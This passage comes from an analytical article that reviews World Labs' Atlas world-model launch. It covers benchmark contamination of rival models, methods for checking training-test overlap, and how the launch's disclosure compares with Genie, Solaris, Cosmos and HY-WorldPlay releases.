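higher to erase it. Atlas's lead over second-placed Pi3X, which averaged 28.7, doesn't depend on VGGT-Ω at all.

Leaving out the notice was therefore more a failure of disclosure than a reason to reject the ranking. It also doesn't seem like an attempt to mislead, since mentioning the notice would have made Atlas look better. World Labs may have finished its tests before 18 August, or may not have seen the notice. Still, two weeks was long enough to add a footnote, and anyone using the table to choose between the rivals needed one, because VGGT-Ω drops behind Depth Anything 3 if its true average is 8% higher.

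This reasoning assumes that contamination always lowers the error, but it doesn't. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) found that overlap between training and test data had inflated the scores of several published medical models. *BhopalMLS* (2026), which tests models on laser scans of city streets, found no such effect. Models scored on average 0.33 percentage points higher on the 180 test scenes that didn't overlap with the training data than on the 306 that did. In a version of the test with more categories, they scored 0.08 points lower on the scenes without overlap. Those models were labelling objects, not estimating depth, so the results are only loosely comparable.

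Contamination could even raise a model's error if the model had memorised wrong depths. VGGT-Ω's true error would then be lower than World Labs measured, but it would have to be 30% lower to match Atlas's average.

A reader who completely distrusts the VGGT-Ω scores can exclude them. Atlas then has the lowest error on six datasets and ties with Pi3X on Tanks and Temples, so its first place doesn't depend on the direction of the bias. However, excluding the scores also removes Atlas's strongest rival on four of the seven datasets.

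### The retrained model

On 8 September, a week after the Atlas launch, the VGGT-Ω developers released their training code and a retrained checkpoint, which they want researchers to use as the reference for future comparisons. Two days later they published lists of the sequences they had used from eight training datasets. Outsiders can search those lists for test scenes.

The developers revised their paper on 27 October, adding new scores for the billion-parameter version. These presumably come from the retrained checkpoint, since the paper refers readers to the repository for details. The table compares them with the scores Wang and colleagues published at CVPR, a computer-vision conference. Depth errors are absolute relative errors (AbsRel), in thousandths. The camera score runs from 0 to 100 and rewards estimates of the cameras' relative positions and directions that are less than three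 degrees off.

| Dataset | Depth error, original | Depth error, revised | Camera score, original | Camera score, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7-Scenes | 58 | 60 | 29.6 | 27.4 |
| NRGBD | 10 | 11 | 89.7 | 90.1 |
| ETH3D | 12 | 12 | 49.8 | 51.5 |
| DyCheck | 38 | 39 | 38.4 | 35.9 |
| Sintel | 97 | 94 | 35.3 | 35.5 |
| TUM-Dynamic | 41 | 40 | 30.2 | 30.0 |

The changes are small and go in both directions, so the original scores weren't far off, at least on these six datasets. Scores got worse on both measures only for 7-Scenes and DyCheck. Contamination might explain that, but so might ordinary variation between training runs or the lower image resolution the developers used when they retrained the model (416 instead of 512). To isolate the effect, they would have to train clean and contaminated versions at the same resolution, preferably several times each.

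The paper has no scores for Tanks and Temples, DTU, KITTI or ScanNet, so it can't settle whether Atlas's one loss was real. A 5.5% change would be within the range of the shifts in the table.

The method of correcting the scale could matter far more. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) scored 52 models under one set of rules in *SpatialArena*. They found that fitting the same predicted depths by ordinary least squares, which is sensitive to outliers, raised the errors of VGGT-Ω and a version of Depth Anything 3 by 55% to 59% compared with a more robust fit. World Labs hasn't published its fitting method.

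Model size also affects the comparison. The largest VGGT-Ω, with 10 billion parameters, isn't available for download from the repository. In the original paper, its depth error was 14% lower than the smaller version's on 7-Scenes, 30% lower on NRGBD and 25% lower on ETH3D. Applying those reductions to World Labs' figures for VGGT-Ω gives errors of roughly 39, 7 and 9, about level with Atlas's 37.8, 6.5 and 9.3. This estimate doesn't contradict World Labs' benchmark claim, which was limited to open-source models. The revised paper leaves the larger model's scores unchanged, but they could also be inflated if that model shares the contaminated ancestor.

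World Labs' index of posts, which runs to 12 November, lists no correction and no new comparison with the retrained checkpoint. The company could have edited the launch post without announcing it, but there is no public sign that it reran the test.

### Whether Atlas had seen the test scenes

The assumption that Atlas itself is uncontaminated is a weaker point in the case for accepting the ranking than VGGT-Ω is. World Labs trained Atlas from scratch, so it didn't inherit contamination from another developer's checkpoint, but its undisclosed training data could still have included test scenes. That would bias the result in Atlas's favour and also affect its lead over Pi3X.

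Atlas would lose first place if its true error were more than

$$\frac{28.7}{25.3} - 1 \approx 13\%$$

higher on average. Contamination from a single benchmark probably wouldn't be enough. If only ScanNet were affected, for example, Atlas's true error there would have to be about 36, nearly three times the published 12.4. A modest advantage on all seven datasets could change the winner.

ScanNet is an obvious dataset to check because developers often train on it. Wang and colleagues did, and *VG3R* (2026), which adapts a video-generation model for 3D reconstruction, was also trained on it. Training on some ScanNet rooms and testing on others isn't contamination, but the model has still been trained on images from the same kind of camera and building.

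That practice didn't obviously help VGGT-Ω, whose ScanNet error was about three times Atlas's. *OmniVGGT* (2026) attributes the poor ScanNet scores of similar models to noise in the reference depths, which makes flat walls and floors look bumpy, so a model that correctly predicts a smooth wall loses points. Noise alone can't explain the gap with Atlas, because World Labs tested Atlas on the same dataset. Atlas may have learned the depth camera's typical mistakes from other ScanNet rooms, and a list of its training datasets would help to test that.

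### How a developer can check

The easiest step is to name the training datasets and state whether they included the test scenes. *VG3R* does this in a few lines, listing 11 public datasets and confirming that they contained none of the evaluation sequences.

Checking dataset names alone won't reveal every overlap between training and test data. Virtual KITTI, for instance, contains computer-generated copies of real streets from KITTI, so a developer could exclude every KITTI photo and still train on some of the same streets. Overlap is even harder to find in web data, because a tourist's photos of a building in Tanks and Temples could appear under any file name.

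A developer therefore has to search by content. *Towards Reconstructing Geographically Diverse Architecture with 3D Foundation Models* (2026) used a place-recognition model to summarise each scene's images as a set of numbers, compared the summaries from its new test set with those from a common training set, and found no shared scenes. For data with known locations, *BhopalMLS* checked whether the boxes enclosing the test scenes overlapped those enclosing the training scenes.

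The method used to search for duplicates also needs testing. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026), a study of brain scans, tried a simple image fingerprint that flagged 93% of a control set containing no measured duplicates. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), language model developers compared later-stage training data with 30 benchmarks, had a language model judge the closest matches, and removed the severe cases. They also planted contaminated examples to test how well the process worked.

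If a developer finds overlap after training, it can still report how the overlap affects its results. *IronLLM* (2026) compares scores on the original benchmarks with scores on cleaned versions, and most differ by less than 2.5 points. Chen and colleagues keep two datasets with leaked scenes in their detailed results but exclude them from the overall ranking. World Labs could do the same with its seven datasets without revealing where the rest of its data came from.

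Outsiders can't easily check for contamination themselves. *Excess Separability* (2026) reviews tests on language models whose developers had deliberately added benchmark questions to the training data once or twice. Every detection method did little better than chance. Image models may behave differently, but no established test can show from Atlas's outputs whether a particular room was in its training data.

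Testing models on newly recorded scenes is one way to avoid contamination. Chen and colleagues recorded 30 places, including museum halls, alleys and a stairwell, with a handheld laser scanner and three cameras. VGGT-Ω had the lowest depth error on these scenes for both single images and video, so its strength doesn't come only from familiar test data. For multi-view reconstruction, the task closest to World Labs' benchmark, they also ranked 16 models on public datasets, including five of the seven that World Labs used. That ranking had a correlation of only 0.40 with the ranking on the new scenes.

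Much of that difference probably comes from the scenes themselves, which have tilted views and objects at very different distances. To allow for this difficulty, a tester could run Atlas and Pi3X on the same set of rooms, chosen so that neither model could have trained on them, and compare the ratio of their errors with the ratio in World Labs' test, where Atlas's error was 0.88 times Pi3X's. A similar ratio would be good evidence that contamination doesn't explain Atlas's lead. A ratio above 1 would be a reason to ask World Labs what was in Atlas's training data.

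## Comparing the launch with other world-model releases

World Labs competes mainly with other companies, so their launches and its own earlier ones are a better guide than academic releases to how unusual the gaps in its September disclosures were. An academic lab would normally have published far more about Atlas than World Labs did.

Google DeepMind's Genie models generate worlds that a user can explore in real time. The company announced Genie 3 in August 2025. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced its successor on 27 October 2026, with sound, more advanced physics and natural human motion. Runway, best known for video generation, announced Solaris on 31 August 2026, the day before Atlas. Solaris draws working app interfaces frame by frame, with no conventional code underneath.

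The last two models in the comparison have downloadable weights. NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict2.5, from October 2025, generates video for training robots and self-driving cars. Tencent's HY-WorldPlay, from December 2025, generates scenes that people can move through in real time. Both developers update their models often, so the table covers only these versions. Each cell gives the status at launch, followed by any later change. A question mark means the answer is unconfirmed.

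| Item | Atlas | Marble | Genie 3 | Solaris | Cosmos-Predict2.5 | HY-WorldPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | None | None | None at launch | Yes, dated 1 September 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Model card | None | None | List of limitations | ? | Yes | Usage notes |
| Weights | No | No | No | None known | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation code | No | No scores to check | No scores to check | ? | Benchmarks released | ? |
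| Training data | One general phrase | Not described at release | Not described at launch | ? | Number of clips; no full list of sources | Number of clips and broad types |
| Price | None; credits since November 2026 | Four plans at release | None; part of a Google subscription since January 2026 | ? | Free | Free |
| Access | Selected partners; public after 72 days | Limited beta; public after 57 days | Selected testers; US subscribers after about five months | ? | Download | Download |
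| Named users | None | None at release; seven with the API | ? | ? | Robotics and car companies, for the first Cosmos | ? |
| Who ran the benchmarks | World Labs, with outside raters for video | None published | None published at launch | ? | NVIDIA | Tencent |
| Equivalent inputs for rivals | No for video; unclear for reconstruction | No comparison | No scored comparison | ? | Yes, in the first Cosmos camera test | ? |

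### World Labs' earlier launches

World Labs launched Atlas much as it had launched Marble. It opened a limited beta of Marble on 16 September 2025, alongside *Generating Bigger and Better Worlds* (2025), and released the model to everyone 57 days later. Atlas took slightly longer, at 72 days, but this was well within the normal range. Genie 4 reached paying subscribers in 22 days, while Genie 3 took about five months.

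Marble's release came with clearer prices. SiliconANGLE (2025) listed four plans that day, which work out as follows.

| Plan | Price per month | Worlds included | Price per world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 4 | $0 |
| Standard | $20 | 12 | $1.67 |
| Pro | $35 | 25 | $1.40 |
| Max | $95 | 75 | $1.27 |

Marble's commercial rights came with the Pro plan, so an architect could tell that using Marble in paid work would cost at least $35 a month. Foroudian found no comparable price list when Atlas opened a year later.

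World Labs disclosed even more in January 2026, when it launched the World API, which lets developers build Marble into their own products. It provided documentation, sample projects and a pricing page on the first day. World Labs also named seven outside organisations and services:

- Escape.ai turns 2D films into 3D environments.
- Preview lets film directors look for camera angles and capture stills.
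- Fenestra, Interior AI and xFigura use generated worlds in design work.
- Lightwheel works with World Labs on evaluating robots in many different environments.
- SHoP Architects supplied a quotation praising the technology.

None of this measures Marble's accuracy, and a company naturally picks customers who like its product. But sceptical readers can contact customers who are named. A rival architecture firm, for example, could ask SHoP whether the rooms came out the right size. It couldn't make the same check on Atlas, because World Labs didn't name the "select partners".

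The API documentation has since become quite detailed, which is much more useful to a developer planning a product than another demonstration video. World Labs charges 12 cents for a draft Marble world, $1.20 for a standard one and $2.80 to export a high-quality mesh. It also warns customers that switching off automatic top-ups doesn't cap their bill.

In some ways, though, World Labs disclosed more about Atlas than it had about Marble. It called Marble "state-of-the-art" in its release post without publishing a benchmark score, naming a rival or describing the architecture. At the beta stage, it had compared Marble's worlds only with its own earlier results, saying the new ones were larger, more varied and had cleaner geometry. The Atlas post included numbers that readers could test, which made much of the criticism of the launch possible.

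The two launches also shared a phrase that was easier to defend the first time. In the Marble post, World Labs promised "pixel-accurate" and "pixel-perfect" camera control for videos of finished 3D worlds. Once a scene exists as splats, software can calculate exactly where each point belongs on the screen:

$$d\,p = K R^{\top}(X-t)$$

where $X$ is a point in the scene, $t$ and $R$ are the camera's position and direction, $K$ describes the lens, $p$ is the resulting pixel and $d$ the depth. This is the depth-to-point calculation in reverse, and no part of it is a guess. A splat video can therefore follow a camera path almost perfectly even if the generated scene looks nothing like the real place. Atlas can also render splats, but when it generates a frame directly, a neural network has to produce the correct view. The network could easily be a few pixels off. Precision that came almost automatically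 with Marble's renderer is something World Labs would have to measure for Atlas.

The Atlas launch differed from World Labs' earlier launch of RTFM, its real-time model. The company introduced RTFM on 16 October 2025 with an interactive research preview, according to World Labs' *Research & Insights*. With Atlas, the public had to wait 65 days for something similar, the Frameboy demo. World Labs limited Frameboy to a curated list of scenes and kept Viewfinder, which accepts a user's own images, behind a waiting list for another week.

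### Google's Genie models

Google DeepMind was also secretive about Genie 3, but it was more open about the model's weaknesses. It first offered a preview to a small group of researchers and creatives. The Decoder reported several limitations at the time:

- The user or agent could take only a restricted set of actions.
- A session lasted a few minutes at most.
- Simulations with several agents weren't reliable.
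- Real locations weren't geographically accurate.
- Readable text appeared only if the prompt included it.

A game developer could read that list and rule out using the model for a multiplayer game without trying it, but the Atlas launch post contained no such list.

Google opened a public version, Project Genie, on 29 January 2026. Bellan (2026) reported in *I built marshmallow castles in Google’s new AI world generator* that it combined Genie 3 with an image generator and Gemini, and was available to Google AI Ultra subscribers in the US. Google warned in *Project Genie* that worlds might not follow prompts or real physics, that characters could be slow to respond and that each generation stopped after 60 seconds.

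The public version was also weaker than the model Google had announced. It lacked "promptable events", which let a user change the world while exploring it, and had a shorter time limit than the preview's few minutes. So the gap between Atlas's launch claims and Viewfinder's limits is fairly normal. A company can give a few testers its best settings and everyone else a configuration that is cheaper to run. But Google told users what was missing, which made the difference easy to see.

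Genie 4 followed the same route more quickly. At first, only selected trusted testers could use it, according to Gangwar's *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (2026). *Genie 4 is now available* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reported that Google had begun offering it to eligible Ultra subscribers by 18 November, but had not yet fully explained the technical improvements over Genie 3 publicly.

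Subscribers can at least test the claim of better physics in a rough way. A ball that falls two metres should take

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 2}{9.8}} \approx 0.64 \text{ seconds}$$

to land. Someone could generate a room with a door of ordinary height, drop a ball from the top of the frame and time the fall. Ten balls that took anywhere between half a second and two seconds would suggest that the model had learned how falling looks without learning how fast it happens.

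Camera control in Genie 3 is harder to test the way one would test Atlas, because users steered with keyboard commands and there was no exact target pose to compare with the result. Users could still turn in a full circle and check whether the same objects were there at the end. That tests whether the world is consistent, but not whether the camera turned exactly 360 degrees.

### Solaris and Runway's other world models

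Runway went further than World Labs by publishing a paper on Solaris. Runway's *Research Papers* dates it to 1 September, a day after the announcement, and credits 21 authors. World Labs credited the Atlas post to the "World Labs Team".

The abstract of *Solaris* (Alaluf, Geyer and Alarcón, 2026) explains a good deal about the method. It describes a model that takes mouse movements as input and generates the next view of the screen. The method uses few-step distillation, in which a fast model learns to reproduce in a few denoising steps what a slower one does in many. The model is also trained on its own outputs, which gives it practice at recovering from small mistakes. A model trained only on clean frames may not recover, so a slightly blurred button in one frame can become an unreadable smudge a few seconds later.

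Runway also acknowledged in *Introducing Solaris* (2026) that generating every frame is still more expensive than serving a finished web page. It gave a resolution of 720p and said that an interface stops feeling interactive after a delay of about half a second. World Labs gave no speed for Atlas on launch day.

Solaris is also difficult to compare with rivals. *Runway's Solaris renders apps with no code beneath* (Linford, 2026) reported that Solaris had beaten an interface coded by a Claude model. But a coded shop needs a payment button that charges a card, while a generated shop can show a convincing confirmation page without selling anything. Judges who rate the look of the screen would not penalize Solaris for this, so a fair test would also have to count how many orders went through correctly.

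Runway isn't consistent about publishing papers. On 3 September it announced GWM Worlds 2, a research preview that generates 720p video with sound at 24 frames per second. Runway's research list includes the model beside the Solaris paper, but names only "Runway" as the author, and the "Read Paper" link leads to another page on Runway's site. World Labs did something similar when it asked people to cite a blog post as a journal article.

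An older Runway model is more relevant to Atlas's benchmarks. Runway's *Introducing GWM-1* (December 2025) presented a family of models that users can control with camera poses, robot commands or audio, including GWM Worlds, which generates explorable environments. World Labs justified its text prompts by saying that the other models in its camera test didn't accept cameras as a native input. That may well be true of the five it chose, but a commercial competitor with camera control had existed for almost nine months.

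Runway might also have objected to such a comparison, because GWM-1 runs in real time and has only a fraction of a second for each frame, while Atlas could take much longer. World Labs could have addressed this by reporting both models' running times. Even an imperfect comparison with GWM Worlds would have revealed more about Atlas's camera control than one with a sixth model prompted with text.

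### What NVIDIA and Tencent publish

NVIDIA's Cosmos releases show how much a large company can disclose about a world model without disclosing everything. In its January 2025 paper on the first Cosmos models, NVIDIA said it had collected about 20 million hours of raw video and cut it into roughly 100 million clips for the main stage of training. It also broke the footage down by subject, including 20% nature and 11% driving. A robotics company could see from this that the training data included plenty of footage of streets and hands, not only scenic drone shots.

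NVIDIA disclosed the hardware as well: 10,000 of its H100 chips over three months. If each chip performed about $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second the whole time, the total for the whole family of models would be

$$10{,}000 \times 4 \times 10^{14} \times 7.8 \times 10^6 \approx 3 \times 10^{25} \text{ operations}.$$

Two numbers from NVIDIA are enough for a reasonable upper estimate, though the real figure is probably lower because chips sit idle and training runs fail. World Labs has published neither number for Atlas.

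NVIDIA reported training Cosmos-Predict2.5 on 200 million clips and released versions with 2 billion and 14 billion parameters, along with code and benchmarks. Tencent trained HY-WorldPlay on about 320,000 clips of real and synthetic scenes. Because training sets vary this much in size, World Labs' description of Atlas's training data as "a large diverse corpus" could mean almost any amount.

The biggest omission in both open releases is a full list of video sources. NVIDIA said the first Cosmos models used proprietary datasets and publicly available internet videos, but it didn't list them. In August 2024, 404 Media had reported on leaked documents in which NVIDIA staff discussed downloading videos from YouTube and other sites for an internal project called Cosmos. NVIDIA said it was complying with copyright law. Publishing a model's weights doesn't settle whether its training data included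 a benchmark's test scenes.

"Open" releases can also have geographical limits. Tencent's licence for HunyuanWorld 1.0, an earlier model in the same family, excludes the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. A researcher in Paris could download the files, but the licence wouldn't permit their use.

### Whether openness brought better evidence

Open developers still run their own benchmarks and, like closed ones, can choose weak models for comparison. The first Cosmos paper contains both a good test and a poor one.

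NVIDIA ran a better comparison for camera control. It tested a camera-controlled version of Cosmos against CamCo, which also takes camera paths as numbers, and estimated from the finished videos how closely each model had followed its path. Both models therefore received the same kind of instruction, and NVIDIA could measure their error instead of relying on votes. World Labs' camera test neither gave the models the same kind of instruction nor measured their error.

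For 3D consistency, NVIDIA compared Cosmos with only one other model, VideoLDM, which its own researchers had published in 2023. Beating a two-year-old model shows progress, but it doesn't show whether Cosmos was better than the alternatives available in 2025. World Labs compared Atlas with much more recent models, but a different fault in its test also gave the developer's model an advantage that readers could easily overlook in the final score.

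The benefit of openness comes later, when other people can test the model without the developer's approval. Tencent's developers reported that HY-WorldPlay kept scenes consistent over long periods and compared well with existing methods. *Orbia* gave it a camera-control score 12 points below the average for models that take paths or movement commands. *WorldCrafter* also measured a larger rotation error for it than for most of the other models included in both tests. These results don't refute Tencent's claim, because camera control is different from consistency, but they do correct the impression that a customer might get from the launch alone.

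Outside tests can also help a developer. Chen and colleagues could test VGGT-Ω on new scenes because it was downloadable. Its low error on those scenes was more reassuring than any rerun on the old benchmarks would have been, given the contamination warning.

Testing a model doesn't always require its weights. Seedance 2.5 is a closed commercial model, yet both *PROWBench* and Lu et al. tested it by submitting inputs and collecting outputs. Atlas became testable this way on 12 November.

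A downloaded model is still better evidence in one respect, because it stays the same. If a tester measures Atlas through the API in December and finds an error twice as large as World Labs reported, the company can reply, perhaps correctly, that it has changed the model since September. With Cosmos, two laboratories can run the same file and work out why their results differ. World Labs could provide some of this benefit without releasing the weights by keeping the September version available through the API under a fixed name.

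### Independent benchmarks in 2026

There are now enough public tests that a developer doesn't need to design its own. Fei-Fei Li of World Labs co-authored one of them, *WorldScore*, which researchers at Stanford published in 2025, more than a year before the Atlas launch. It contains 3,000 test cases and scores camera control among other qualities. Tencent said its HunyuanWorld-Voyager model ranked first on the benchmark. World Labs didn't report a WorldScore result in the Atlas post.

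| Benchmark | What it tests | Some of the models on it |
|---|---|---|
| *WorldScore* | Control, quality and motion in generated worlds | HunyuanWorld-Voyager |
| *Orbia* | Camera control and consistency of 27 models | HY-WorldPlay, Lyra 2.0, SANA-WM, Seedance 2.5 |
| *PROWBench* | Following an exact camera path | SANA-WM, MiniMax H3, Seedance 2.5 |
| *SpatialArena* | Depth and 3D reconstruction by 52 models | VGGT-Ω, Depth Anything 3 |

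No outside group appears to have tested Atlas on any of these by early December. NVIDIA is well represented, with Lyra 2.0 and SANA-WM as well as Cosmos. Lyra 2.0 did best of the eight models that appear in both *Orbia* and *WorldCrafter*, which is much stronger evidence for it than a win on a test designed by NVIDIA would be.

Developers know a public benchmark in advance, so they can tune a model for it or train on similar scenes without breaking any rule. A company that does badly can also leave the result out of its launch. *WorldScore* would have been a useful addition to World Labs' private camera test, but a high score wouldn't have been conclusive either.

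The leaderboards also cover only some of what these models do. A test that requires an exact camera path suits Atlas, but it doesn't suit a model steered by keyboard and makes little sense for Solaris, which may have no camera. A low score or an absence from a table can therefore reflect a model's interface as much as its quality.

### The argument over closed releases

Some companies have stronger commercial reasons for secrecy than others. World Labs sells access to its models, so it could lose customers if it gave them away. NVIDIA has more reason to give models away because people need chips to run them, and it sells chips. Its greater openness partly serves its business, so it isn't strong evidence that NVIDIA is more honest than World Labs. AMD also sells chips, so World Labs might have more reason to publish weights once the sale is complete.

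According to The Decoder, Google DeepMind said that a limited preview of Genie 3 would help it identify risks early. This safety argument has some force for Atlas too, because a model that can reconstruct a building from two or three photos could help someone study the layout of a stranger's home. A company that runs the model on its own servers can block such a user or add a filter after the first complaint, but it can't do much about copies that thousands of people have already downloaded.

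World Labs didn't cite safety in the launch post, and safety wouldn't explain most of what it left out. For example, publishing the number of votes in a camera test wouldn't help anyone reconstruct a stranger's house. Google limited access to Genie 3 but still disclosed where the model failed.

A closed launch mainly hurts people who have to make decisions before they can test the model. SiliconANGLE reported on launch day that the benchmark results helped to distinguish Atlas in a very competitive market, but readers couldn't tell whether the results justified that distinction. World Labs announced its agreement to join AMD 27 days later, when the public still couldn't use Atlas. AMD was already World Labs' technical partner and could presumably examine the model for itself. But a film studio deciding whether to wait for Atlas, or a small competitor whose customers were asking about it,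 had to rely on the blog post.

World Labs could have allowed independent testing without sharing its weights or training data. It could have given a university lab access in August, let the lab choose the scenes and rival models, and agreed in advance that the lab could publish any result. The main risk for World Labs would have been a disappointing score, which customers would have wanted to know about.

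### How unusual Atlas was

World Labs withheld the weights, which was normal for a commercial world model. It also ran its own benchmarks, which was normal too, and NVIDIA and Tencent did the same. Restricting a preview to selected users without giving a price was close to standard practice. The missing price list became harder to excuse in November, because World Labs had published clear pricing plans for Marble a year earlier.

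World Labs named no partners for Atlas, which was ordinary for a preview. Marble's release post named none either, though the World API launch did. World Labs described its training data more vaguely than NVIDIA or Tencent did and gave no quantities, but neither of those companies fully listed its sources. Atlas's level of disclosure isn't very unusual for a closed model.

It was somewhat unusual to launch with technical claims but no paper. Google didn't publish a paper with Genie 3, but it also didn't claim to beat named rivals by particular margins. Runway showed with Solaris that a company could have a paper ready within a day. World Labs can be criticized in the same way for not releasing its evaluation code. This matters little for a product like Marble, which came without scores, but it matters a great deal for Atlas because the launch depended on its scores.

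The lack of any list of Atlas's faults matters more than the lack of a model card. Google listed Genie 3's faults in ordinary prose. World Labs itself had said in its Marble post that the back of a table or the far corner of a room might be less crisp than the centre, and that some regions could break down into artifacts. It could have written a similar paragraph about Atlas in a few minutes.

The unequal inputs in the camera test are probably the least typical part of the launch, though not unique. Lu and colleagues also compared models with different inputs, but reported a separate average for each group, so readers could see how much the interface might matter. World Labs disclosed the difference in its post but put all five wins in a single chart as evidence that Atlas was better.
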